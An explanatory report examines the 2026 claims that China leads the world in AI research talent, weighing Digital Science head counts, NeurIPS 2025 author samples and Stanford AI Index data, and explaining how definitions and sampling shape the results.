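# The March 2026 reports that China leads in AI talent: what was measured and what it shows

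## What The Economist reported in March 2026

*China is winning the AI talent race*, published online by The Economist on 25 March 2026, examines where the world's artificial-intelligence (AI) researchers study and work. It argues that China has taken the lead in AI talent and is still extending it, after a long period in which people based in the West produced most of the leading research. "Talent" here means university scientists, doctoral students and company laboratory staff who do AI research.

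The evidence is mainly of two kinds. One is a count of researchers by the data firm Digital Science. The other is The Economist's own analysis of the people who presented papers in December 2025 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest and most prestigious AI research conference. From these and a few smaller sources The Economist drew the following claims:

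- China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. An active AI researcher, in Digital Science's count, is someone whose publications show current work on AI. Per head of population China still trails the West.
- More papers at NeurIPS 2025 had a first author based in China than in either America or Europe, which had never happened before. The first author is the person named first on a paper, in AI usually the one who did most of the work.
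- About half of the authors at that conference started out in China, up from 29% in 2019.
- More Chinese researchers stay in China after their first degree, and more of those who took a graduate degree abroad go back.
- Around two-fifths of Chinese university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), roughly double America's share. China's AI researchers are also younger, and nearly half of them are students.
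- If the trend of the past decade continues, top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one in 2028.

The Economist cautioned that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, so they may have stronger reasons to present at NeurIPS, while many of America's best researchers work in company laboratories that publish little. It added that America still draws more foreign talent than any other country. Retellings of the story tend to omit these reservations. The notes to *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*, The Economist's podcast reading of the article, include only the head count and the forecast of a growing lead. City AM, a London business paper, headlined its version *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, although China must have passed Britain some time ago to have more researchers than America, Britain and Europe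 together.

### Why talent counts as an input

The article opens with a remark by Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs the most sought-after AI chips. In a question-and-answer session late in 2025, Huang asked himself whether the United States could fall behind China and replied, "The answer is absolutely yes." The Economist presented this as a worry about people. America has the most advanced AI companies, plenty of capital and a steady supply of Nvidia's chips, but its supply of researchers looks less secure.

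A laboratory that wants to build a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, needs computing power, data, money and people who know how to design and train it. With enough money it can order chips fairly quickly, but a researcher takes most of a decade to train and can then take that knowledge to another country. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) added the contest over researchers to the older ones over chips, data and computing power. Huang divides AI into five layers (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications). Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* places talent at the model layer and treats the rivalry between America and China there as essentially a contest for elite researchers.

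Talent also attracts attention because it is relatively easy to measure. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) described it as indispensable and one of the most clearly quantifiable inputs. Researchers sign their papers, name their employers and often post their degrees online, whereas companies rarely disclose what data they train on. But being easy to measure does not make talent decisive. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, named American advantages that a count of researchers does not capture, including access to advanced chips and the larger, more varied user bases of companies such as Google and Meta.

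Huang also has a commercial interest in what he says about China, since Nvidia wants to sell chips there. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports that Huang argued in August 2025 that American companies should be able to serve the Chinese market, partly because so many AI researchers are there. At an Nvidia conference in Washington that October, he said that America could lose the race but was "well ahead today". The Economist ended its article by quoting Huang again, this time saying that "winning developers is everything". Developers, the people who write software, are a far larger group than the researchers who write conference papers.

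### Who produced the evidence

Digital Science is a technology company that provides data and software to universities, funders and publishers. Its counts come from Dimensions, a database that links publications to grants, patents, clinical trials and policy documents. Its chief executive, Daniel Hook, wrote the company's July 2025 report on China's rise in AI research, which Ellis (2025) summarised for the press in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. In The Economist's article, Hook predicts that China's trained workforce will produce a great many companies, which a count of publications cannot confirm.

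The Economist did its own analysis of the 2025 NeurIPS conference, using a method used earlier by MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, an American research organisation. In June 2020 MacroPolo released the Global AI Talent Tracker, which studied where NeurIPS authors of 2019 had studied and where they worked. The Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* names Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee as its authors. A second edition covered the 2022 conference. MacroPolo closed in 2025 after eight years, and its team explained in a notice on its website that the institute would turn its research towards supporting its own programmes.

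Sheehan had meanwhile moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. There, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang looked up 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had taken their first degrees in China and were working in America at the time. They found 87 still at American institutions, and The Economist used this result as its main evidence that America's appeal has not vanished.

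Damien Ma, who founded MacroPolo, became director of Carnegie China, the Carnegie Endowment's East Asian centre, in December 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In September 2026, Ma and Binyi Yang published a third edition of the tracker with a much larger sample from the same conference. So most of the conference evidence, including the later study that might check The Economist's results, comes from one method and a small group of people. If the two analyses of 2025 agree, that is good reason to think neither sample was a fluke, but not much reason to think NeurIPS authors are representative of AI researchers in general. Digital Science's count is more independent because it does not rely on NeurIPS, though it is also based on publications.

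### How a paper gets into NeurIPS

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, while other fields use journals. For NeurIPS, authors submit a full paper some months ahead, and several reviewers assess it. In 2025, authors had a week in late July to answer the reviews. Reviewers then discussed each paper with its authors, and afterwards with an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers. Authors learned the outcome on 18 September, according to the schedule NeurIPS gave its reviewers.

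The fact sheet of NeurIPS (2025) lists 21,575 submissions and 5,290 acceptances, or about one in four. The acceptance rate was 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. MacroPolo inferred from this selectivity that NeurIPS authors are roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and the phrase "top AI researchers" in The Economist's article has the same basis. The inference is loose because an acceptance rate describes papers, and a typical paper has six or seven authors who may have contributed very unequally. The rate also leaves out good researchers who never submit.

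The conference has also grown. The group that analysts call the top tier came from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 and from nearly four times as many in 2025. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) acknowledges that this growth has made decisions less consistent, because the main programme needed more than 20,000 reviewers and so large a pool adds noise. This noise matters less for a comparison between countries than for an individual author, because lucky and unlucky decisions should roughly cancel out. A difference between countries in who chooses to submit would still bias the comparison.

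### Where one researcher counts

A hypothetical researcher, Lin, earns a first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then a PhD in Pittsburgh, and then takes a job at a company in Beijing. Yang Zhilin, one of the returnees whom Sheehan and Zhuang describe, followed a similar path. He graduated from Tsinghua in 2015, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and went back to China to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

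The conference studies define origin as the country of a person's first degree, so Lin's *origin* is China. The first degree stands in for nationality, which papers do not record. This works for most people, but if Lin had grown up in Beijing and gone to college in Ohio, Lin's origin would be the United States. When The Economist writes that half of the authors "began their careers" in China, it also means first degrees, not first jobs.

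*Place of work* is the country of the institution that a researcher names on a paper. Doctoral students count, so Lin works in the United States while studying in Pittsburgh and in China afterwards. Origin and place of work are easy to confuse, as Huang's 2025 remarks show. Axios quoted Huang as saying that about half of the world's AI researchers "are in China", while The National (2025) reported that half of them "are Chinese". The second version includes Chinese researchers who work abroad, as Lin did in Pittsburgh, and the first does not.

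Multinational companies also make place of work harder to define. Kaiming He, another Tsinghua graduate, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. According to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he and his colleagues there wrote the paper on deep residual networks that is, by *Nature*'s count, the most cited of this century. That work counts as Chinese by location and American by the employer's headquarters. MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020) used headquarters to describe the staff of American institutions, but physical location to determine where researchers from China had ended up.

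The *retention rate* is the share of researchers from a country who now work there. The *return rate* is the same share among only those who took a graduate degree abroad. Lin counts toward both. A classmate who never left Beijing raises China's retention rate but doesn't affect its return rate, so retention can rise because more people return, because more never leave, or both.

| Measure | Lin as a doctoral student in Pittsburgh | Lin in a job in Beijing |
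|---|---|---|
| Origin | China | China |
| Place of work | United States | China |
| China's retention rate | Lowers it | Raises it |
| China's return rate | Outside the calculation until the PhD is complete | Raises it |
| Number of active researchers | One more for America | One more for China |

All of these entries depend on Lin continuing to publish. If the Beijing company keeps its research secret, Lin will drop out of the conference samples, and eventually out of Digital Science's count, even while doing the same work.

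The table also shows the difference between a *stock*, the number of researchers in a country at one time, and a *flow*, the number entering or leaving over a period. Lin's move home is a flow of one. The conference studies do not track such moves directly. They compare where each author from a single year earned a first degree with where that author works now, and some of them call the result a flow. The Carnegie Endowment, for instance, gives a 30-to-1 "balance of talent flows" between China and the United States, meaning that 30 Chinese-origin authors work in America for each American-origin author working in China. That ratio is the result of decades of migration. It does not count Lin, who spent years in Pittsburgh but is now back in Beijing.

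According to The Economist, most Chinese researchers already in America have stayed there, while China's share of the total has grown quickly. Both can be true if the growth comes mainly from the flow of younger people who start in China and do not leave, rather than from the existing stock of researchers abroad moving back.

### What "winning" could mean

The Economist's headline could refer to the country that trains the most researchers, the one that employs the most, or the one whose laboratories build the best systems.

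The evidence for China is strongest on training, if training means a first degree. Lin's doctorate, the stage at which people learn to do research, was American, and a measure of origin doesn't count it.

China's lead as an employer is smaller and more recent. The Economist reported that about 37% of NeurIPS 2025 authors worked at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones. Three years earlier, America led by 42% to 28%. A five-point lead at one conference leaves room for doubt, particularly if American companies are publishing less than they used to.

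The Economist did not compare AI systems, but it named one Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, as an example of what researchers educated entirely in China can do, and it described America as home to the most advanced companies. Six months later, Ma and Binyi Yang described much the same order. They wrote that every few months a leading American laboratory releases a state-of-the-art model, and a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, follows close behind.

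## Head counts of AI researchers by Digital Science and the Stanford AI Index

No country keeps a register of AI researchers, so anyone counting them has to rely on public evidence. Digital Science, the source of The Economist's head count, uses publications. These include work in journals and at smaller conferences, from universities whose staff never present at NeurIPS.

Ellis's summary of Hook's July 2025 report, *DeepSeek and the New Geopolitics of AI*, gives a total for China but does not explain how Hook arrived at it. The Economist does not explain its newer comparison of China with the West either. Other producers of AI statistics describe their methods, showing which decisions a head count depends on.

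### How a database turns papers into people

Counting AI researchers from their papers requires deciding which papers are about AI, and software does this because there are far too many for people to read. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) uses figures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The figures cover journal articles, conference papers, online repositories, books and theses in English and Chinese. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses OpenAlex, an open database of more than 260 million publications. A program searches the titles and abstracts of computer science papers in the database for terms from a list that includes 2,369 AI topics. A paper that uses a standard neural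 network to spot diseased crops may count as AI under one of these systems but not the other.

The choice of definition can change the total number of publications more than tenfold. Hook's data contain about 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports on a white paper that counted 273,900 in China alone. The white paper, produced by two Shanghai institutions and a part of the publisher Springer Nature, put China's share at 29%, which implies about 940,000 worldwide. The wider definition probably includes many scientists who use AI as a tool in another field. The narrower one is closer to what most people mean by an AI researcher, but it makes the result depend more on exactly how Digital Science defined AI research.

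Next, the database provider has to work out which papers belong to the same person. This is hardest for Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. About a fifth of China's population has the surname Wang, Li or Zhang, and the spelling "Wei" stands for many given names with different Chinese characters or tones, so a great many people can appear in English-language journals as Wei Zhang. Providers try to tell them apart by employer, co-authors and subject, and by a personal identification number where authors supply one.

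The software can wrongly merge or split researchers' profiles. Merging ten people called Wei Zhang into one profile lowers China's count by nine, while splitting one Wei Zhang into two profiles after a change of employer raises it by one. Both errors also distort ages, because a merged profile has a long publishing history and looks like a senior scientist, while a split one looks like two people near the start of their careers. A database that splits profiles too readily would show a Chinese workforce larger and younger than the real one. Digital Science did find a large and young workforce, although a field that has grown as fast as Chinese AI would be young in any case. The American count is open to the same errors, since many researchers there also have Chinese names.

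Databases assign a country by place of work, as the conference studies do. Our World in Data counts an article once for each country with at least one author there, so country totals for papers overlap. An article by five people in Shanghai and one in Boston adds one to China and one to the United States. Totals for people should overlap less, but a professor with posts in both cities must still be assigned to one country or counted in both. For multinational companies, the rule can vary within one source. Stanford HAI groups AI publications by the authors' affiliations, but in its list of the 100 most cited papers it places each organisation in the country of its headquarters.

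Counting researchers also requires deciding who is "active". Databases record publications, not jobs, so this means choosing a period and perhaps a minimum number of papers. Suppose that every year 100 doctoral students at a university publish one paper each, then graduate and leave research, and 100 new students replace them. A count of everyone who published in the past year finds 100 people. A count over the past five years finds 500, although only 100 of them are doing research at any one time. The longer period inflates the figure most in countries where many students publish once and stop. China could well be one of them, because many of its universities have required doctoral students to publish before they graduate.

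Digital Science seems to require more than one paper before it counts someone as an AI researcher. Its 2025 figures for China, the European Union (EU) and the United States add up to 60,000 researchers, about the same as the number of AI papers published worldwide in 2024. If those papers had four authors each on average, they would have 240,000 author credits in total. Even if a quarter of the credits belonged to people elsewhere, the rest would average three papers per researcher in one year, which is high for a workforce with so many students. A minimum number of papers would explain this, since it would exclude many of the students who publish once. But the average of four authors is an assumption, and a narrow definition of "AI researcher" could produce the same result.

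The Economist's chart of Digital Science's data divides researchers into students, early-career, mid-career and late-career. Papers rarely state whether an author is a student, so databases usually estimate career stage from the time since a person's first publication. This estimate can be wrong for people with unusual careers. An engineer who first publishes at 40 looks like a student, and a doctoral student who published as an undergraduate may look like an early-career researcher. The estimate also doesn't show who will stay in research, so a large share of students can mean a large future workforce or many people who will leave the field.

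### The figures of July 2025 and March 2026

*China Has AI Lift Off*, from the Australian higher education news site Future Campus, gives Hook's totals as 30,000 AI researchers in China, 20,000 in the EU and 10,000 in the United States. It gives no figure for Britain, and neither does Ellis or Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025), which covered the report on the day it came out.

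By these figures, China has three times as many researchers as America and 1.5 times as many as the EU. The EU and America together have as many as China, so adding Britain puts the three combined slightly ahead. Eight months later The Economist reported that China was ahead of all three. It gave no totals, so the size of the lead is unknown.

Rounding could explain the difference. If Hook rounded to the nearest 10,000, China's unrounded figure could have been from 25,000 to 35,000, so China might already have been ahead in 2025.

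It is also possible that China pulled ahead in the meantime. Hook's data ended in 2024, while The Economist's career-stage chart runs to 2025, which suggests that Digital Science supplied a newer count. If Britain had 3,000 researchers (a made-up number), China would have needed to grow only about 10% more than the three Western places to draw level. But publication databases fill up slowly. The Georgetown data that Our World in Data updated in October 2025 stopped at 2023. A count for 2025 made by March 2026 would probably be missing some papers, and the share missing may differ by country.

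A third possibility is that the two counts treat students differently. Ellis credits China with 30,000 active researchers "and a massive student and postdoctoral population", which leaves unclear whether the 30,000 includes students. The 2026 figures clearly include them, since The Economist reports that students make up 47% of China's researchers and about 30% of the West's. If the 2025 totals left students out, adding them at these rates would give China about 57,000 researchers and the EU and America together about 43,000. China would then lead unless Britain had more than 14,000. This reading fits both reports, but neither confirms it. Without totals or a date for the 2026 data, it is impossible to tell which figures the newer claim rests on.

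If Hook's 30,000 included students, and the student shares were about the same as in 2026, then China had about 16,000 researchers past the student stage. America had about 7,000, and the EU and America together had about 21,000, even without Britain. On this reading, China is level with the West as a whole only when students are counted, but it leads America with or without them.

The same comparison is possible for 2026 without knowing the totals. Non-students make up 53% of China's researchers and about 70% of the West's. China would therefore have more non-student researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined only if its total were more than about 1.32 times theirs (0.70 divided by 0.53). "More than the three combined" could mean 1.05 times or 1.5 times, so it doesn't establish whether China leads when students are excluded. Students could still reasonably be included, because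 doctoral students do much of the experimental work in AI laboratories and today's students will be most of the next decade's senior researchers. But a head count gives a student with two papers the same weight as the head of a laboratory.

### Researchers per head of population

Hook's rounded totals of 2025, divided by current populations, show roughly how far China trails the West per head:

| Place | AI researchers, 2025 figures | Population | Researchers per million people |
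|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30,000 | 1.41 billion | 21 |
| United States | 10,000 | 340 million | 29 |
| European Union | 20,000 | 450 million | 44 |

On these figures, China would need about 41,000 researchers to match America's rate and about 63,000 to match the EU's. The EU's rate would still be higher than China's even if Hook had rounded the counts to the nearest 10,000. America's might not be, because its true count could then be as low as 5,000, which is only 15 per million people.

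These rates also limit how large China's lead could be in 2026. America, Britain and the EU have about 860 million people combined, and China has 1.64 times as many. If China has more researchers than the three combined but fewer per head, its total must be between 1 and 1.64 times theirs. To lead without counting its students, China would need a total 1.32 times theirs. That is in the middle of the range, so The Economist's statements don't show whether China has reached it.

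The total number of researchers is more useful than the rate per head for judging whether a company can hire enough specialists to train a frontier model. The company needs a few hundred or a few thousand of them, regardless of the country's population. The rate per head is a better guide to how common AI expertise is across an economy and how much room a country has to expand. China's low rate implies that it could add many more researchers before reaching the EU's current density.

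### The Stanford AI Index leaves China out

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the same AI Index, appears to contradict Digital Science. One of its main findings is that the United States is "still home to more AI talent than any other country".

The data come from Zeki, a company that collects information about people who work in AI but does not cover China. Stanford HAI's appendix describes the data as 658,000 "top AI talent (outside of China)" and lists 21 countries. China therefore could not have ranked first, however many researchers it had. The chapter's section on talent mentions the restriction, but it is missing from the list of main findings at the front, which is the part most readers and journalists will see. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* describes Zeki's own 2025 report as covering about 800,000 people in 115 countries,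 also without China.

For the countries it does cover, the AI Index gives 220,520 people in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany, 34,370 in Britain and 31,450 in Canada. The American figure is 22 times Digital Science's, or about 650 per million people compared with 29. A difference that large comes mainly from counting different groups of people, rather than from errors in either database.

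Zeki looks for people who have contributed to AI through research, collections of data or new models. According to Stanford HAI, it aims to find people who create new products and intellectual property for their employers, rather than people who only apply technology already on the market. Zeki reconstructs each person's career from information online and assigns them to the country where they worked in a given year. Among the Americans it lists, 42% have a doctorate, 34% a master's degree and 13% a bachelor's degree. Zeki's list can include an engineer who has published a widely used model but no papers, whom a head count based on publications would miss.

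### Why two counts can rank places in opposite order

Since only one of the sources includes China, they cannot disagree about whether China is ahead of America. They do disagree about America and the EU, which both of them cover at least in part:

| | Digital Science, 2025 figures | Zeki data in the AI Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Publications | Research, data and models, with careers traced online |
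| China | 30,000 | Not covered |
| European Union | 20,000 | 120,500 in eight member countries |
| United States | 10,000 | 220,520 |

Digital Science counts twice as many AI researchers in the EU as in America, but Zeki counts 1.8 times as many in America as in the eight EU countries it covers, which include Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. For the EU to match America in Zeki's count, the other 19 members would need to have 100,000 researchers between them, about twice as many as Germany has.

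The most likely reason is that Europe has many universities whose staff and students publish, while America has a large technology industry whose employees often do not. Counting people by their publications therefore favours Europe, and counting them by career records favours America. America's advantage in Zeki's data would probably shrink if the company counted only people who had recently published, and the EU's advantage in Digital Science's data would probably shrink if Dimensions included company employees who do not publish.

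Zeki's method is biased towards countries where people describe their careers online in a form the company can collect. Zeki lists 6,280 people in Japan and 6,610 in Singapore, although Japan has about 20 times as many inhabitants and a long history of computer science. Singapore has an unusually high concentration of researchers, but Japan's figure still looks too low. A Chinese total compiled in the same way might also be too low, so adding China to the list would not necessarily produce a fair comparison.

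It is hard to guess whether the United States or China would lead on Zeki's definition. China also has large technology companies, and their engineers would add to its total too. China's count would have to rise about sevenfold from Digital Science's 30,000 to match Zeki's figure for the United States. The wider definition raises the American count 22-fold and the EU's at least sixfold. China would stay ahead if its increase were closer to America's, but would fall behind if it were slightly below the EU's minimum. Digital Science's ranking is therefore reasonable evidence about people who publish, but weak evidence about everyone who builds AI.

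### The fall in arrivals to America

Stanford HAI's other finding about talent is that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year. Leaving out China matters less here, because the finding compares the United States with itself in earlier years.

The wording suggests arrivals, but the chapter illustrates the finding with net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. America's net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. Both figures are 12-month averages, apparently of people per month, so the net gain would be about 3,900 people in 2022 and about 310 in 2025. If the percentages also describe net flow, more departures may explain part of the fall, and arrivals would then have dropped less than the headline implies.

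Even in 2025 America gained more people than any other country on the list. Britain came next with an average of 5.2 a month, while India lost 16.9 and Canada 7.1. America's gain of 310 was about 0.1% of its stock of 220,520, and even the peak gain of 3,900 was less than 2%. America can therefore lose nearly all of its net inflow and still have the most researchers for years, so both halves of Stanford HAI's finding can be true. The effect would build up slowly, as fewer people arrive to replace those who retire or leave.

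The most recent figures are the least certain. People often take a while to update their career profiles after a move, and until they do, Zeki lists them at their last known residence. Stanford HAI says it uses averages partly because of these delays, but averaging only smooths the line and doesn't add moves that nobody has recorded yet. Zeki also lists people only after they have contributed something to AI, which adds a second delay. Someone who moved to America in 2025 has had a few months to do so, compared with eight years for someone who moved in 2017.

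If missing records explained part of the fall, other countries' flows should have shrunk towards zero at about the same time. India's large net loss did become much smaller near the end of the period, as a chart on the Stanford HAI website shows, but a real drop in the number of Indians moving to America would have the same effect. Late records would affect the decline between 2022 and 2024 less than the 80% fall in the final year, and the 2027 edition of the AI Index may revise the final year's figure upwards.

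Zeki's 2025 report concluded that as many leading AI workers were leaving America as arriving, which Tech.co calls the "break even" point. Hook's report goes further, saying that America is "overwhelmingly losing talent to China", as quoted by Future Campus. Zeki's data are a poor test of that claim because they include nobody based in China, and a researcher who returned to Beijing without updating an online profile could still be counted in the American total. Most of the Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed had stayed in America, so an overwhelming loss would have to involve people unlike them, perhaps recent graduates.

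## The Economist's sample of authors at NeurIPS 2025

Digital Science gives equal weight to everyone who publishes often enough to be counted. The Economist's other main source covers far fewer people, but all of them wrote papers that NeurIPS accepted, and The Economist looked up where they had studied. Such a sample can therefore show where leading researchers come from and where they go, which publication records alone do not.

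### How The Economist drew and traced the sample

NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of the papers submitted in 2025. The Economist drew 600 of the accepted papers at random and listed everyone named on them, almost 4,000 people. It then searched for each person's degrees and employer, partly with AI tools and partly by hand. A paper gives only an author's name, affiliation and perhaps an email address, so information about education had to come from personal web pages, online CVs and similar sources.

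The Economist sampled papers rather than people, so someone with five accepted papers was about five times as likely to enter the sample as someone with one. This gives the heads of large laboratories, who sign many papers, more weight than a doctoral student with a single paper. The Carnegie Endowment counted 25,677 different authors on 5,823 accepted papers, a total that probably includes the conference's smaller programmes. At the 6.7 authors per paper in The Economist's sample, those papers would list about 39,000 names, so the average author would be on about one and a half papers.

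The sample includes all of a paper's authors, although City AM described them as "presenting researchers". Usually only one or two authors present a paper. The main meeting was in San Diego, with satellite events in Mexico City and Copenhagen (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025). The sample also includes authors who could not travel, such as those who failed to get an American visa.

Tracing people is the step most open to error, because common Chinese names cause confusion here as they do in publication databases. Mixing up two researchers named Wei Zhang often won't change the recorded origin, since both probably earned their first degree in China. But it could easily change the recorded location of their graduate school, so the return rate is more prone to error than the figures on origin.

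### What the method takes from MacroPolo

The approach goes back to MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), which studied the 2018 conference. Of the 3,824 authors there, 1,087 had Chinese surnames. MacroPolo traced a random sample of 69 of them and used it to estimate that about 955 authors, a quarter of all authors, came from China. Of those, 59% worked at American institutions and 33% at Chinese ones.

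For the 2019 conference, MacroPolo stopped relying on surnames. It randomly selected 675 authors with accepted papers and traced all of them, according to *Mapping AI’s Talent Pipeline*. The 2022 edition used the same method. The Economist used the same conference and definition of origin, and also treated accepted authors as the top tier of the field, but its sample was about six times as large as MacroPolo's 2019 sample.

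MacroPolo also had a category for elite researchers, roughly the top 2%. In the 2018 study, these were the 113 researchers whose papers the organisers chose for talks, while most accepted papers appear only as posters. Ten of the 113 were Chinese-born, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join one. MacroPolo described the United States in 2022 as still "far and away the leading destination" for this group.

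The Economist's results do not separate out the top 2% of papers. A random draw of 600 papers would include only about a dozen of them, too few to compare countries. One sign of Chinese strength at that level is that a researcher from the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models led one of the top papers of 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. But one paper doesn't show how common such work is, and America could still lead at the very top even though China leads among all accepted authors.

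### The changes since 2019

The figures below cover the 2019, 2022 and 2025 conferences. Those for 2025 are The Economist's, and most of the earlier ones come from MacroPolo's data.

| Measure | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of Chinese origin | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Authors of American origin | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Authors working in America | 59% | 42% | 32% |
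| China's retention rate | about 34% | 58% | 68% |
| China's return rate | 12% | no figure | 28% |
| Share of America-based authors who are of Chinese origin | 27% | 38% | about 35% |

A few of the 2022 entries come from less direct sources. The American share of 18% is from press coverage of MacroPolo's study, as quoted by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site. Sheehan and Zhuang pointed out that MacroPolo's published findings gave no retention rate for that year, so The Economist presumably calculated its 58% from the underlying data. Carnegie China later arrived at 57%.

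China's share of authors by origin rose by 18 points between 2019 and 2022, but by only four in the next three years. The Economist's comparison of 2025 with 2019 is accurate, but it makes the rise look more recent than it is. China's share by place of work kept growing quickly after 2022, because more of the people who started there were staying.

America's share fell, but its output grew because the number of accepted papers nearly quadrupled over the period. If each country gets credit for papers in proportion to the number of authors there, America's output rose from about 840 papers to about 1,690, and China's rose from about 160 to about 1,960.

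Some researchers whose papers were accepted in 2025 might not have got one into the smaller 2019 conference. The series shows how the make-up of accepted authors changed, but it is weaker evidence of whether the best few thousand researchers changed in the same way.

### Staying and returning

The rise in China's return rate from 12% to 28% explains little of the rise in retention. City AM reports that around three-fifths of the Chinese-origin authors in 2025 continued their studies in China, so at most two-fifths took a graduate degree abroad. If 28% of those returned, they account for about 11 of the 68 percentage points in China's retention rate. The other 57 points come from people who did not go abroad for a graduate degree.

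In MacroPolo's sample from 2018, 35% of Chinese-born authors had gone to graduate school in China. Applying that share to 2019, when the return rate was 12%, gives about 8 points from returnees and 26 from people who had studied in China. Since then, the contribution from returnees has grown by about 3 points and the contribution from people who stayed by about 31. The 2018 figure comes from only 69 people, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion that people who stayed account for most of the growth.

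Authors from other countries had also become less likely to work abroad by 2022. MacroPolo found that 42% of all authors worked outside their country of origin, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Excluding Chinese-origin authors, the share fell from about 51% to 42%. Nearly all Indian-origin authors in the 2019 sample worked abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample worked in India. Part of the increase in Chinese retention up to 2022 may therefore have had causes not specific to China, such as travel restrictions during the pandemic.

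America continued to depend on people who started in China. About 35% of the authors working there in 2025 had a Chinese first degree, roughly as many as had an American one. The proportion was 27% in 2019, when 31% had American degrees. It has not clearly changed since 2022, because the apparent fall from 38% to 35% is within the sampling error. (Carnegie China's larger study found a small rise.)

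The Economist's figures also imply that about 22% of Chinese-origin authors worked in America in 2025, compared with 56% in 2019. The conference grew so much that this smaller share was a larger number of people. But America's intake from China did not keep up with the number of researchers China was educating.

### The universities behind the figures

Nine of the ten universities that educated the most authors as undergraduates were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4% of authors and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for 1%, as 凤凰网 relayed. MacroPolo had already found Tsinghua ahead of every other university "by a wide margin" in 2019.

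These percentages correspond to about 160 people from Tsinghua and 40 from MIT. Much of the difference is due to size. Tsinghua admits well over 3,000 undergraduates a year and MIT about 1,100, so the number of NeurIPS authors per graduate is fairly similar. The ranking is good evidence that several Chinese universities educate many future AI researchers, but it doesn't show that a given student would be more likely to become one there than at MIT. The order near the bottom of the top ten is also unreliable, because a university with 1% of the sample could gain or lose a quarter of its authors by chance.

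### Where the authors work

The Economist reported two sets of figures on where authors work. The shares in the table, 37% for China and 32% for America, come from a sample of 600 papers and are subject to sampling error. The other set is a complete count of the conference's first authors, with 2,152 in China and 1,810 in America, so it has no sampling error.

The published shares fit the sample better than the first-author count. First authors from China account for 37.0% of the Carnegie Endowment's total of 5,823 papers, and those from America for 31.1%. China's figure matches its published share, but America's rounds to 31%, which does not. The figures are 40.7% and 34.2% of the main programme's 5,290 papers, and neither matches. The first-author count gives both published shares only if the total is between 5,739 and 5,746 papers. The Economist could have reached such a total by leaving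 out about 80 papers whose first author it could not place, but that would be quite a coincidence.

The sample's other results also suggest that the 37% and 32% probably describe all authors in the sample. If 51% of authors are of Chinese origin and 68% of those work in China, they make up about 35% of all authors. That leaves about two percentage points of the 37% for people of other origins working in China, which is plausible. The similar result for first authors is a separate piece of evidence.

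First authors are often doctoral students, while the full list of authors also includes their supervisors and senior colleagues. Students make up an unusually high proportion of China's researchers, so counting only first authors might exaggerate China's position. This is less of a concern because China's lead is about the same size in the sample of all authors.

How credit is divided can still change the ranking. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes a widely shared chart of papers at a global AI conference, which gave each institution full credit for every paper it appeared on. The chart's compiler, Lopushanskyy, also ranked institutions by first author, and Tsinghua came first with 174 papers, followed by three other Chinese universities. But when he split the credit for each paper among all its institutions, mainland China had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%.

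That last comparison covers only the mainland. MacroPolo's study of 2018 treated institutions headquartered in Hong Kong as Chinese, and The Economist may have done the same. Several Hong Kong universities publish heavily in AI, so whether they are counted as Chinese could account for a good part of the gap between China and America at NeurIPS 2025, which was 342 first authors.

Praas and colleagues analysed the affiliations on all accepted papers independently of The Economist and MacroPolo, using OpenReview, the website where NeurIPS handles its reviews. They concluded that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the field. According to KrASIA, which used the same group's data, Tsinghua was the most common affiliation, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. These findings support the picture of two dominant countries, but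 a ranking of institutions cannot confirm the size of the gap between them.

### How large the sampling error is

A different random draw of 600 papers would have given slightly different results. For 4,000 authors chosen independently, the 95% margin of error for a share of 51% is 1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 4,000), or about 1.5 percentage points either way.

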